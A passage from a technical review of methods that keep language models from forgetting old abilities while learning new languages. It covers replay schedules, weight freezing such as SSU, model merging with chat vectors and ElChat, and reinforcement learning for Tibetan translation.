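| Replay on Demand | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 points |

The model trained with the scheduler learned German slightly better than the one trained with a fixed share, but its general test scores fell further. The scheduler's main advantage is that developers do not have to run several trainings to find a good share, although they do have to train the reference model and score twice as many passages as they use. Thede and colleagues reduced this extra work by using a 4B model to choose the passages for a 35B model, which kept its old abilities about as well as it did with a fixed share of 32%.

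*When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method for studying vocabulary with flashcards. The program schedules each passage separately. A passage that the model predicts poorly returns at the next step, while one that it predicts well each time returns after growing gaps, for example 1, 6, 15 and then 38 steps. Old passages fill up to a fifth of each batch.

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on recent English text and tested it on school mathematics. It solved 77.6% of the problems before this training. Afterwards it solved 38.8% without replay, 76.7% with the timetable, and 6.8% when the same share of old text was mixed in at random. Training with the timetable took 15% longer than training without replay.

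Random replay is unlikely to be worse than no replay in general, given the results in Basque, Québec French and speech. The model trained with random replay scored almost the same on MMLU as the one without replay (50.0% against 51.4%), so it may have kept its knowledge but lost the ability to write answers in the expected form. The figures come from one training run per method. The timetable is also sensitive to its settings. A smaller model answered 49.6% of questions about old Wikipedia text correctly with a 20% share of old passages, but under 24% with a share of 5% or 35%. Atreya and colleagues, who work mainly at the bank NatWest, have not released their code or test questions, which makes the result hard to check.

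The Basque study and Replay on Demand also suggest opposite schedules. Elhady and colleagues needed English only in the first tenth of training, when Replay on Demand uses the least old text. The starting models may explain the difference. Llama 2 had been trained on very little Basque and lost its in-context learning within a few steps, whereas Qwen3.5 was already competent in German and forgot gradually. For a language that is nearly new to the model, waiting for signs of forgetting before adding any old text would be risky. A developer could include a fixed share of old text from the start and let a scheduler adjust it later.

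### When the original data are secret

Replay is easiest when the model's makers have published their training data. An early example is *InstructAlign*, in which Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2023) taught BLOOMZ, whose training data are public, seven local languages of Indonesia, including Javanese and Balinese. They had only about 2,000 translated sentences per language, which they turned into exercises such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. For each new exercise, the model also trained on one old example, drawn from a set of 100,000 from its original instruction training.

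With these exercises, the smallest BLOOMZ model improved from 22.2 to 30.6 on tests in the new languages, and from 61.2 to 63.8 in English and Indonesian, which it had already learned. The choice of exercise also mattered. When a larger version was trained on translation instead, its score in the two old languages fell from 65.5 to 62.1 despite the replay. The tests in the old languages only measured whether the model could tell positive text from negative, so they are weak evidence about other abilities.

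When the data are secret, developers must use a stand-in. Public web text has worked for base models. Kotha and Liang used an open imitation of the data behind the first Llama models in their Basque experiment, because Meta has not released the data for Llama 3.1. Thede and colleagues had no access to Qwen's data and replayed text from NVIDIA's Nemotron models instead. In German, this prevented 93% of the rise in loss on general text but only 43% of the drop on general tests. They suspect that NVIDIA's text is not close enough to what Qwen learned. A team that uses a stand-in should test the abilities it wants to keep and not rely on the loss on general text.

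For an instruct model, developers can add public collections of requests and answers to the web text. When Kotha and Liang trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to operate websites, mixing in such a collection raised its accuracy on the new task by up to 4.5%, but they did not measure how well it kept its old abilities. Other models or people wrote these answers, so training on them can replace the model's own behavior with theirs. Developers can avoid this by having the model write its own replay text, as Marek and colleagues did, and by penalizing changes in its predictions. If the model must keep refusing harmful requests, the replay text should include such requests with the model's original refusals.

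## Can the weights that carry old abilities be protected?

Instead of adding old data, a developer can stop some of the weights from changing. In the two-weight example, freezing the weight that mattered most to old abilities prevented 99% of the damage. A real model has billions of weights, so the developer first has to work out which ones to freeze.

Yamaguchi and colleagues developed a method called Source-Shielded Updates (SSU) to protect the weights that carry old abilities. It needs a small sample of source-language text before training starts and no old data after that.

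### How SSU chooses what to freeze

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices. Each matrix W takes a list of numbers x, called activations, and computes a new list y = Wx. Each column of W holds the weights that multiply one input, and each row holds the weights that produce one output.

SSU has four steps:

1. Run the starting model on 500 source-language samples of 2,048 tokens each and record the activations that enter each matrix.
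2. Give the weight in row i and column j the score |θ_ij| · ‖X_j‖. Here |θ_ij| is the size of the weight, and ‖X_j‖ is the overall strength of input j (the square root of the sum of its squared activations across the sample).
3. Add up the scores in each column and freeze the half of the columns with the highest totals.
4. Train on target-language text as usual, but cancel every update to a frozen column.

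The score comes from Wanda, a method for finding weights that can be deleted from a model without much harm. SSU does not freeze the vectors that represent tokens or the final layer that predicts them.

Suppose a matrix has the rows (2, 0.1, 0.5) and (1, 0.3, 0.5), and its three inputs have strengths of 1, 10 and 2.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of weight sizes | 3 | 0.4 | 1 |
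| Strength of the input | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| SSU score | 3 | 4 | 2 |

If SSU freezes only one of the two columns, it freezes the second, because that column's weights are small but multiply a strong input. A method based only on weight size would freeze the first.

The paper is inconsistent about what freezing a column protects. It defines a column as the weights attached to one input feature, but it also states that freezing a column leaves one output unchanged, which is true of freezing a row. In the example, both outputs can still change through the first and third columns. The appendix compares deleting a column to removing a neuron, which fits the definition because the neuron that supplies that input would no longer have any effect.

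Scoring a 7B model took about 95 seconds, compared with nine and a half hours for the training itself.

### What SSU saves

Yamaguchi and colleagues compared SSU with full fine-tuning, AdaLoRA and two other ways of updating only some of the weights. Half fine-tuning (HFT) freezes about half of the weights, choosing whole matrices at random. Gradient-mask tuning (GMT) calculates an update for every weight from the new text, then applies only the larger half. The selection changes during training, so any weight can eventually change.

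The table gives averages for the 7B model over the five languages. The loss in English is measured on the four tests of chat, instruction following and mathematics.

| | Loss in English | Translation into the target language | Reading in the target language | MMLU in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 20.1 | 33.4% | 30.4% |
| SSU | 5.9% | 31.0 | 40.3% | 33.3% |
| AdaLoRA | 9.0% | 19.9 | 31.8% | 29.9% |
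| HFT | 18.0% | 29.8 | 37.7% | 32.2% |
| GMT | 27.7% | 30.9 | 38.5% | 31.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 34.1% | 30.7 | 39.3% | 32.5% |

The model learned about as much with SSU as with full fine-tuning, and lost about a sixth as much of its old abilities. SSU's small lead in the target languages may be due to chance. The 13B model showed the same pattern, losing 4.7% with SSU and 32.3% with full fine-tuning.

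The 7B model also kept more of its other abilities. Its safety score fell only from 85.1 to 85.0, and its coding score fell by about 10%, compared with 50% under full fine-tuning. Only 1.0% of its chat answers mixed languages or were not in English, far fewer than with HFT or GMT.

Even with SSU, the AlpacaEval score for open-ended answers fell from 32.6 to 27.0, or 17%, which is a larger loss than the average. That test probably exaggerates losses, but users might still notice a decline in conversation quality.

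GMT's poor result shows the danger of using the new text to choose which weights to change. The weights with the largest updates are the most useful for predicting Igbo, but many of them may also be important for English.

### Why LoRA forgets less and learns less

AdaLoRA came second in preserving English but learned almost nothing. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) had reported a similar trade-off.

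LoRA limits how a weight matrix can change. With rank 8, matrix A condenses thousands of input values into eight numbers, and matrix B turns those numbers into corrections to the output, so the corrections can respond to only eight patterns in the input. This limits the disturbance to old abilities, but it also leaves little capacity to learn the vocabulary and grammar of a new language.

Yamaguchi and colleagues saw the trade-off again with S2FT, a method that trains a small part of one type of matrix. With as many trainable weights as rank-8 LoRA, the model lost 3.3% on the English tests and gained 2.3% on the Igbo ones. With as many as rank-64 LoRA, it lost 8.2% and gained 15.0%. SSU trains far more weights than either version of S2FT, yet with it the model lost only 4.0% and gained 30.7%, so the choice of weights evidently matters as well as the number.

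AdaLoRA might have learned more with a higher learning rate. Yamaguchi and colleagues list the same rate for every method. In *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2026), Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues found that methods like LoRA need a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning and learn too little otherwise. Their LoRA models, with rank 62 and a higher rate, got better at translating into the new languages, but the models' average score on general English tests fell from 63.1 to 56.1.

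*Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* showed that LoRA does not always reduce forgetting. In the Basque study, LoRA preserved in-context learning but did not improve the model's answers much.

### Why freeze whole columns?

To find out which parts of SSU matter, Yamaguchi and colleagues trained several variants of the 7B model on Igbo. They froze half of the weights in each matrix in every variant, but chose those weights in different ways.

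| What was frozen | English instructions obeyed | AlpacaEval | Translation into Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 67.5% | 32.6 | 23.0 |
| Highest-scoring columns (SSU) | 67.0% | 25.0 | 37.1 |
| Random columns | 56.4% | 12.5 | 37.3 |
| Columns with the largest weights | 49.7% | 8.9 | 36.6 |
| Rows | 54.8% | 11.3 | 36.9 |
| Individual weights | 45.7% | 7.7 | 38.3 |
| Nothing (full fine-tuning) | 36.9% | 5.2 | 36.7 |

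All the variants learned to translate into Igbo about equally well, but they differed greatly in how much English ability they kept. Freezing the highest-scoring individual weights preserved only slightly more English ability than freezing nothing.

Yamaguchi and colleagues think freezing columns works best because it keeps whole features intact. A more specific reason may be that changing a weight has more effect when the input it multiplies is stronger. If training changes W by ΔW, the outputs change by ΔW·x. In the example above, changing a weight in the second column therefore has ten times the effect of an equal change in the first. Freezing the whole second column prevents all of those large effects.

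Freezing individual weights by score doesn't protect every weight that reads the strongest input. In the example, the two highest-scoring weights are 0.3 (score 3) and 2 (score 2). Freezing only those two would leave the 0.1 in the second column free to change, even though it reads the strongest input.

Another experiment in the study supports this explanation. Yamaguchi and colleagues replaced the Wanda score with one that uses only the strength of the input, not the weights. Performance on English tests fell by an average of 4.3%, almost the same as the 4.0% with the normal score. When they chose columns by the size of their weights alone, it fell by 17.9%, more than when they chose columns at random (13.5%).

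A third score, the Fisher information, did slightly better, with a drop of 3.5%. It averages the squared gradient of the loss for each weight, which roughly estimates the curvature in the formula for forgetting. Computing it requires gradients, whereas the other scores need only ordinary runs of the model.

Developers do not need the model's original training data to compute the scores. The main experiments used samples from OLMo 2's own instruction data, but Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, worked about as well. Cutting the sample from 500 texts to 128 also made little difference. SSU is therefore easier to use than replay when a model's training data are secret.

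### The trade-off that remains

Freezing more columns protects English but eventually limits what the model can learn. Yamaguchi and colleagues varied the share of frozen columns from 0 to 87.5% while training on Igbo. Chat and safety scores generally rose with the share, while most Igbo scores tended to fall. Above 37.5%, scores on the Igbo version of MMLU dropped sharply and translation from Igbo into English also got worse.

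The researchers recommend freezing half of the columns for general use, at least 60% if preserving old abilities matters most, and less than 40% if learning the new language does. These figures come from one model and one language, so a developer should treat them as starting points.

The drawback of freezing was clearer on OLMo 3, the newer model that forgot less to begin with. After training on Igbo, its English test scores fell by 1.1% with SSU and 5.9% with full fine-tuning. Its Igbo test scores rose by an average of 17% with SSU and about 21% with full fine-tuning. Its mathematics score still fell from 85.3 to 77.7 with SSU, about two-fifths of the drop under full fine-tuning.

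With only 20 million tokens of Igbo, SSU still protected the OLMo 2 model's chat ability better than full fine-tuning did (27.9 against 17.1 on AlpacaEval). It raised the translation score from 23.0 to 28.9, slightly less than full fine-tuning did (30.9), so freezing weights did not make up for the shortage of text.

The evidence for SSU has gaps. The main tests used a single family of models, and the check on OLMo 3 covered one language and a model from the same developer. Yamaguchi and colleagues did little tuning of any method and did not combine SSU with replay, although a developer could use both. The two could complement each other, since SSU limits which weights can change and replay influences how those weights change.

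### Training only the neurons tied to a language

Gurgurov and colleagues train only a few weights tied to the target language and freeze the rest, whereas SSU freezes only the weights that matter for English.

They looked at neurons in the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. For each neuron, they measured how often it was active on text in each of twelve languages, including Maltese, Welsh, Georgian and Nepali. They then divided each of the twelve rates by their total to get shares p_k and calculated the entropy:

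−Σ p_k log p_k

A neuron's entropy ranges from 0, if it is active in only one language, to log 12 (about 2.5), if it is equally active in all twelve. The researchers took the 5% of neurons with the lowest entropy, removed those that were rarely active, and assigned each of the rest to the language or languages in which it was most active.

In Llama 3.1 8B, this gave anywhere from 1,150 neurons (for Georgian) to 6,020 (for Welsh). Gurgurov and colleagues trained only the weights that feed into these neurons or carry their output, which made up 0.2 to 1% of the model. They trained on up to 100 million tokens per language.

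The table shows averages over the twelve languages. IA³ is a method that learns only scaling factors for some of the model's activations.

| What was trained | Six tests in the target languages | Translation into the target language | Six general tests in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.6 | 11.6 | 63.1 |
| Neurons tied to the language | 33.0 | 16.6 | 63.0 |
| The same number of random neurons | 29.9 | 15.8 | 58.8 |
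| LoRA | 28.4 | 15.6 | 56.1 |
| IA³ | 30.1 | 12.0 | 63.2 |
| All weights | 11.9 | 9.3 | 25.5 |

Training the selected neurons improved the models' performance in the target languages without lowering their average English score. The comparison with full fine-tuning is unfair, however, because properly tuned training would not normally do as badly as full fine-tuning did here. Full fine-tuning made the models worse even in the languages they were learning, and it reduced accuracy on a set of easy science questions from 86% to 24%, about the level of guessing. Noisy updates may have contributed, since the models processed only two passages at a time.

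Training randomly chosen neurons is a better comparison, because it involves the same number of weights and the same settings. The model learned to translate into the new languages almost as well as it did with the selected neurons, but its general English performance fell by more than four points. Selecting the neurons seems to have helped more with keeping old abilities than with learning to translate.

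It is somewhat surprising that the selection protects English, because English was not one of the twelve languages in the calculation. A neuron could count as specific to Nepali and still be active on English text. The English tests were all multiple-choice, the kind that showed the least damage in OLMo 2, and the study did not test conversation, coding or refusals.

Results varied by language and model. Llama improved most in Maltese, by 8.8 points on average, but got 1.1 points worse in Georgian, the language with the fewest selected neurons. Mistral Nemo 12B improved by 17.7 points in Maltese and got worse in Slovenian, Nepali and Latvian. The researchers suspect that some of these sets of neurons were too small. Training on more text usually helped, but scores in Maltese and Lithuanian fell, which could also mean that the selected neurons had no capacity left.

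### Choosing layers by their role

A simpler option is to freeze whole layers. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and earlier research suggests that the first layers interpret the input language, the middle ones work with meanings shared across languages, and the last ones produce the output language. If so, a model could learn a new language by changing only its first and last layers.

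Salim, Ku and Pao tested this on Javanese and Sundanese in *Positional Cognitive Specialization* (2026). They trained Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, on 52,000 machine-translated instructions and answers. In each run, they trained a certain number of layers, counted from the front, the back, or both ends.

Training the last ten layers was enough for the model to translate words into the new language with high accuracy, while training the first ten gave no improvement. For translation out of the new language, training the early layers helped, but training the late ones made almost no difference until the trained layers extended to the front of the model.

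Training the first four and last four layers came within 2 to 3% of full fine-tuning. Performance dropped when the eight trained layers were closer to the middle, and training the eight middle layers barely changed how well the model translated words. The same pattern appeared with LoRA.

The study provides good evidence about where a model learns a language, but much less about whether it keeps what it already knew. Salim and colleagues state that their method does not harm the model's other languages, but all four of their tests involved Javanese or Sundanese. One result shows forgetting within the new language. Training the last layers first and the front layers afterwards made translation into the new language almost 10% worse than training both together.

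### The best layers to protect depend on the task

If the middle layers hold knowledge shared across languages, restoring their original weights should repair some of the damage. Ahuja and Blevins (2026) tested this on Gemma 3 4B, a base model with 34 layers, in *Parameter Alignment Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Expert Language Models* (later retitled *Specializing Without Forgetting*). They trained the model on 32 languages from five families at once. Its average reading comprehension score in those languages fell from 69.9% to 60.2%, but its translations improved greatly.

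They then restored six layers at a time and measured the effect. The table gives the lowest and highest change across the five language families, in points.

| Layers restored | Reading comprehension | Translation into English |
|---|---|---|
| 6th to 11th | +3.1 to +5.0 | −5.2 to +3.9 |
| 11th to 16th | +4.9 to +7.1 | −11.0 to −2.9 |
| 28th to 33rd | +0.1 to +0.9 | −29.9 to −12.2 |

Restoring the 11th to 16th layers helped reading most but worsened translation into English in every family. The changes that had damaged reading were apparently useful for translation. No single set of layers was best for both tasks, so a developer who chose layers using only a reading test could harm translation without noticing.

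Ahuja and Blevins also tried protecting layers during training. This time they trained a separate model for each family, either freezing the 11th to 16th layers or adding a penalty to the loss:

0.05 × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here θ stands for the current weights in those layers and θ₀ for their original values. The penalty lets the weights move but discourages large changes.

The average reading comprehension score was 69.6% without protection, 71.1% with frozen layers and 71.3% with the penalty. The protected models learned the target languages slightly less well. In Javanese, for example, perplexity fell from 17.6 to 7.7 without protection and to 8.6 with either method.

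These methods had little forgetting to prevent, since even the unprotected family models scored almost the same as the starting model. The family models were trained at a lower learning rate and for fewer steps than the model trained on all 32 languages, so dividing the languages by family may not be the reason for the limited forgetting. Each family model was also tested on its own family's languages, and only the Germanic model was trained on English, so the averages do not show how well a model trained on Javanese retained English. On related languages left out of the training, protection recovered about one point of reading comprehension, but the scores stayed below those of the starting model.

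Protecting weights during training did not improve translation overall. When Ahuja and Blevins froze layers 6 to 11, the set that had looked best for translation, the average score fell from 44.1 to 43.1. Training all the layers and then restoring those six raised it to 45.2. They suggest that freezing layers changes how the others learn, whereas restoring layers after training keeps what the others learned without that constraint.

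The largest improvement came from restoring the 28th to 33rd layers, which had seemed the most important to leave alone. Restoring them had badly damaged translation in the model trained on all 32 languages. In the model trained on Austronesian languages, including Javanese and Samoan, the same change cut the share of translation requests that returned nothing from 57.5% to 7.0% and raised the translation score from 25.0 to 40.3. It also undid some of the new learning, as perplexity in the Austronesian languages rose from 6.75 to 7.95.

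## Can lost abilities be restored by combining models' weights?

Ahuja and Blevins repaired some of the damage after training by putting back a few of the original layers. Developers can also do arithmetic on the weights of whole models, which requires no further training and no examples of the lost abilities.

### Adding and subtracting models

Developers often release both a base model and an instruct model made from it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, subtract one from the other:

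τ = θ_chat − θ_base

The result, the chat vector, has one number per weight, which is the change that instruction training made to that weight. Huang and colleagues continue training the base model on text in the target language, giving weights θ_target, and then add the chat vector:

θ_new = θ_target + τ

Combining two models' weights can restore lost abilities only if both models started from the same weights. In models trained separately from scratch, weights in the same position generally have different roles, so a change that helps one model would be noise in the other.

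The two changes also must not interfere much with each other. In the example below, a model has three weights, all equal to 1.0 before further training.

| | Different weights change | The changes clash |
|---|---|---|
| Change from instruction training | (+0.4, 0, 0) | (+0.4, 0, 0) |
| Change from language training | (0, +0.3, −0.2) | (−0.5, +0.3, 0) |
| Combined model | (1.4, 1.3, 0.8) | (0.9, 1.3, 1.0) |

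The combined model keeps both changes in full when they affect different weights, but the changes can also clash. For example, if instruction training puts the first weight at 1.4 and language training puts it at 0.5, the combined model has 0.9, which may suit neither task.

Klimaszewski, Andruszkiewicz and Birch (*No Train but Gain*, 2024) note that the weight changes learned for different tasks are typically close to orthogonal, meaning they point in nearly unrelated directions. Earlier researchers suspected that this is why adding them works, but it does not guarantee that a combination will be harmless, because two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal.

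Rearranging the formula shows where the risk lies:

θ_new = θ_chat + (θ_target − θ_base)

The combined model is the instruct model plus the weight changes that language training made to the base model. Those changes can still damage instruction following if they alter weights that the instruct model is sensitive to. Adding them may do less harm than training the instruct model directly on raw text, because a base model has few conversation skills to lose.

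### Early results in Chinese and Korean

Huang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens, mostly in Traditional Chinese, and had GPT-4 grade its answers to 80 open-ended questions from 0 to 10. The model scored 7.03 with the chat vector, 6.13 with instruction training on about 80,000 Chinese requests and answers, and 7.37 with both. In Korean, a 7B model scored 6.08 with the chat vector and 4.15 with instruction training.

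They also tested a 7B model in both English and Chinese.

| | English | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B instruct model | 7.91 | 5.23 |
| Base model trained on Chinese text, then on Chinese requests and answers | 1.64 | 6.33 |
| Base model trained on Chinese text, plus the chat vector | 7.04 | 6.58 |

With the chat vector, the model scored 26% higher than the original instruct model in Chinese and 11% lower in English.

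The method sometimes made a model answer Chinese prompts in English. When Huang and colleagues added the chat vector to another Chinese model, the model answered only 20.9% of a set of Chinese safety prompts in Chinese. Halving the vector raised this to 99.9%, but the score for open-ended answers fell from 7.07 to 4.61, and the share of unsafe answers to prompts about insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. Training the model on Chinese requests and answers before adding the halved vector solved all three problems, but this requires the instruction data that the chat vector was supposed to replace.

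### Averaging a model with its original

The chat vector requires a base model, and some developers release only an instruct model. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* describes an alternative called ElChat, which trains the instruct model on the new language and then averages it with the original. In its simplest form, the average is:

θ_average = (1 − α) θ_original + α θ_adapted

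This scales every change made in training by α. In the earlier two-weight example, training moved the model from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so an equal average puts it at (0.5, 0.5). The loss on old abilities falls from 5.05 to 1.26, and the loss on the new language is 0.25, compared with 1 before training. The average removes three-quarters of the damage and keeps three-quarters of the gain because the last part of the move does the most damage and brings the least benefit.

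Real models do not follow such a simple curve. ElChat averaged only the four layers it had trained. The original model's weights made up 30% of the average in the two outermost layers and 50% in the other two. ElChat also copied back the original weights for the conversation markers. The table gives averages over seven languages for Qwen2.5 7B.

| | English instructions obeyed | English mathematics | Translation into the target language | Reading in the target language |
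|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70% | 70% | 18.9 | 50% |
| Adapted instruct model | 40% | 51% | 35.4 | 75% |
| ElChat | 54% | 70% | 38.8 | 69% |
| Adapted base model plus chat vector | 39% | 50% | 33.9 | 75% |

ElChat restored all of the lost mathematical ability but just under half of the lost ability to follow instructions. It also lost some of the improvement in reading. The chat vector's mathematics scores varied widely by language, from 11% for the Tamil model to 73% for the Burmese one, while ElChat's stayed between 66% and 74%.

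Neither method fully restored open-ended conversation. The researchers ran AlpacaEval on the models for Amharic, Bengali and Telugu.

| AlpacaEval score | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.8 | 34.4 |
| Adapted instruct model | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| ElChat | 16.6 | 2.2 |
| Adapted base model plus chat vector | 2.1 | 2.6 |

Llama's near-zero recovery is surprising because ElChat restored about half of the mathematical ability it had lost. Recovery was also low on MT-Bench, at less than a third of Llama's loss. Testing only mathematics would have made ElChat look much more successful.

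### Merging when text is scarce

Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Model Merging for Low-Resource Languages*, used merging to give models an ability they lacked. They trained separate copies of the base model Llama 2 7B on Tamil, Telugu, Odia, Bengali, Tibetan, Uyghur and Mongolian, with some English added as replay. The text ranged from 412 million tokens for Uyghur to 16 billion for Bengali. They trained another copy to solve tasks, using about 160,000 English examples.

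The researchers then merged each language model with the English task model. Their best method, TIES, first discards the smallest changes in each model. If the remaining changes to a weight have the same sign, TIES averages them; otherwise, it keeps only the one larger in magnitude. In the three-weight example, TIES would keep −0.5 and drop +0.4, so the first weight would keep its full language change and none of its instruction change.

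The merged models scored an average of 46.8 on tests in the seven languages. Training the language models further, directly on the same English tasks, gave 42.1, and training them on machine-translated tasks gave 32.9. Merging helped most in Odia, where the score was 56.5 instead of 44.6. In Bengali, the language with the most text, merging scored lower than further training (40.3 against 42.2).

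Tao and colleagues found that TIES discarded more of the task model's changes when a model had been trained on more target-language text. Longer language training probably produces larger changes, which then override more of the task model's changes where the two conflict. The researchers modified TIES to keep more of the task model's important changes.

These results suggest that merging is most useful for languages with the least text. But every test was in a target language, so the results do not show how much English ability the models kept.

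### Merging throughout training

Alexandrov, Raychev and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging*, merge models repeatedly during training. Their method, branch-and-merge, divides the training text into slices and trains two copies of the model, each on a different slice. It averages the copies, makes two new copies of the result, and continues with the next two slices. The total amount of training stays the same.

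Each copy's change has a useful part and an error that depends on its slice and on chance. If the errors are independent, averaging K copies divides their typical size by √K and leaves the useful part intact. With two copies, the error shrinks to about 71%. The model also takes fewer steps in a row, so its weights move less overall.

The researchers adapted Llama 3 8B to Bulgarian with about 82 billion tokens, plus 17 billion tokens of replay.

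| | Bulgarian tests | English tests | Loss on English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.2 | 63.9 | 2.042 |
| Ordinary training | 53.1 | 64.8 | 2.138 |
| Ordinary training, half the learning rate | 52.6 | 65.1 | 2.098 |
| Branch-and-merge | 53.4 | 66.2 | 2.097 |

English test scores rose even with ordinary training, probably because the replay data included English requests and answers. The loss on English text is therefore a better measure of forgetting. It rose by 43% less with branch-and-merge than with ordinary training, but halving the learning rate limited the rise just as well. Branch-and-merge scored about one point higher than the lower learning rate on the tests in each language, a difference that could be due to variation between training runs.

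The choice of replay data mattered more than merging. Adapting Mistral 7B to Bulgarian with only English web text as replay lowered its English score from 59.8 to 51.4, or to 54.5 with merging. With a richer mix that included Wikipedia, code and instructions, the model scored 62.0 without merging and 63.7 with it.

Merging also helped in training the Bulgarian Llama model to follow instructions. Averaging the weights of one copy trained on Bulgarian examples and another trained on English ones produced a model that scored 57.0 in Bulgarian and 70.0 in English. A model trained on all the examples together scored 56.0 and 67.7.

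It is unclear whether branch-and-merge would suit a low-resource language. In a smaller test, the best slices of training data had over 10 billion tokens each, while Yamaguchi and colleagues had only 200 million tokens of Igbo in total. Splitting so little text between copies of the model might leave each copy with too little to learn from.

### Transferring reasoning

Researchers have also used subtraction to transfer reasoning. In *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors*, Oguchi, Wei and colleagues (2025) subtracted the weights of a Qwen model from those of s1-32B, a version of the same model trained to write out its reasoning. They added the difference to EZO, a Japanese model with the same architecture, and tested the resulting model on 30 difficult competition math problems.

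| Share of the reasoning vector added | Correct in Japanese | Correct in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 7 |
| 25% | 6 | 8 |
| 50% | 7 | 13 |
| 75% | 10 | 15 |
| 100% | 10 | 16 |

The steady rise suggests the vector carried some reasoning ability. But the researchers ran the test once and counted a response as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it, which favors models that write long responses. They did not check whether EZO's other Japanese abilities suffered. Japanese is also not a low-resource language.

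### Do these repairs fail?

Yamaguchi and colleagues write that repairs made after training "largely fail to mitigate catastrophic forgetting". They cite the chat vector and their own earlier method, ElChat. They did not test either method, or any other form of merging, in their OLMo 2 experiments, so the claim rests on earlier results from other models.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Huang, Tao and their colleagues mainly test whether a model gains abilities in the target language without instruction data in that language. Yamaguchi and colleagues measure how much of an instruct model's English ability survives. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the ElChat study, Qwen2.5 with the chat vector solved 60% of mathematics problems in Bengali, up from 23% for the starting model, but the share of English instructions it followed fell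 from 70% to 36%.

The type of test also affects the measured loss. Huang and colleagues' 11% loss in English comes from grades given by an AI judge. In the ElChat study, the chat vector models lost about half their ability to follow precise English instructions, but only 21 to 23% on MT-Bench, which also uses graded answers. The gap between the studies is therefore smaller when only graded tests are compared. Some of the remaining gap may come from the 10,000 new tokens in every chat vector model in the ElChat study.

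The existing evidence supports Yamaguchi and colleagues on open-ended conversation. OLMo 2 7B lost 17% of its AlpacaEval score with SSU, whereas after repair with ElChat, Qwen2.5 remained 46% below its starting score and Llama 3.1 remained 94% below. The new tokens make this comparison unfair to ElChat, however. For translation, Ahuja and Blevins found that repairs after training can do better than protection during it.

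A fair comparison of weight averaging and SSU would use the same starting model, text and vocabulary for both. A researcher could take the OLMo 2 models that Yamaguchi and colleagues produced by full fine-tuning, average each with the original in several proportions, and compare the results with SSU models that perform equally well in Igbo or Nepali. The averaging would require no training. The researcher could also average the SSU models with the original, since Yamaguchi and colleagues regard merging as a possible addition to their method.

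## Does reinforcement learning avoid the loss?

Most of the remedies so far train a model to reproduce given text token by token, and Zhang and colleagues blame this for the alignment tax. A sentence usually has several good translations, but SFT raises the probability of only the one in the training data and lowers that of the others, including the one the model would have produced on its own.

A small corpus makes this worse because its texts resemble one another. The Tibetan–Chinese sentence pairs in their study came from a project on image understanding, and many describe pictures. The researchers argue that SFT on such data makes a model overconfident about one narrow style, and that the weight changes that cause this overconfidence damage abilities the model already had. If training instead rewards any answer with the right meaning, the model can keep its own wording and should need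 to change less.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) supports part of this argument with a mathematical analysis of a very simple classifier. Even when every training answer is correct, training the classifier to match the answers' style can shift its boundary between meanings and reverse earlier predictions. Under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning avoids this.

### How the reward works

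Zhang and colleagues trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on Qwen3-4B. They began with SFT on 5,000 examples so that the model could write coherent text in the right script. They then used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning, for one pass through the remaining data, about 90,000 sentence pairs for translation or 15,000 news articles for headline writing.

For each prompt, GRPO samples eight answers from the current model, scores them, and compares each score with the group's average. Training makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

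The score depends mainly on meaning. An encoder, which the researchers trained on matching Chinese and Tibetan sentences, turns the model's answer and the reference answer into lists of numbers. The cosine of the angle between the two lists gives their similarity, s. The reward is:

R = 1.5 × R_sim + 1.0 × R_lang

R_sim is 0 if s is at or below a threshold τ, and (s − τ) ÷ (1 − τ) otherwise. R_lang is 1 if the answer stays in one language and 0 if it mixes languages.

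The paper does not give the value of τ, so this example assumes 0.5. An answer in one language with a similarity of 0.8 has an R_sim of 0.6 and gets a reward of 1.5 × 0.6 + 1 = 1.9. A mixed-language answer with a similarity of 0.9 has an R_sim of 0.8 but gets only 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. If the group's average reward is 1.5, training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely.

Zhang and colleagues add the language reward to the other reward, so it acts as a bonus and not as the hard constraint they call it. With the same threshold, a single-language answer with the wrong meaning earns 1.0, and a mixed-language answer with a similarity above 0.83 earns more. Multiplying the two rewards would have made the constraint strict.

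The language bonus still had a large effect. In one comparison, a model was rewarded for both similarity of meaning and word overlap with the reference. Without the bonus, it mixed Tibetan and Chinese, and the average similarity of its translations fell from 0.62 to 0.23. Keeping the bonus but dropping the reward for word overlap gave the best result, 0.72. This fits the argument that insisting on one wording does harm, although a model trained on similarity alone has an advantage when similarity is also the test.

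### Results in Tibetan

The researchers compared this model with one trained on all the same data using SFT. GPT-5.2 judged the two models' answers in pairs without being told which model wrote which. Some comparisons were ties.

| | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Translation** | | |
| Word overlap with the reference (BLEU) | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.83 | 0.72 |
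| Preferred by the judge | 59.2% | 33.5% |
| Chinese reading test | 41.82 | 46.97 |
| **Headlines** | | |
| Word overlap with the reference (ROUGE-L) | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Preferred by the judge | 35.1% | 51.2% |
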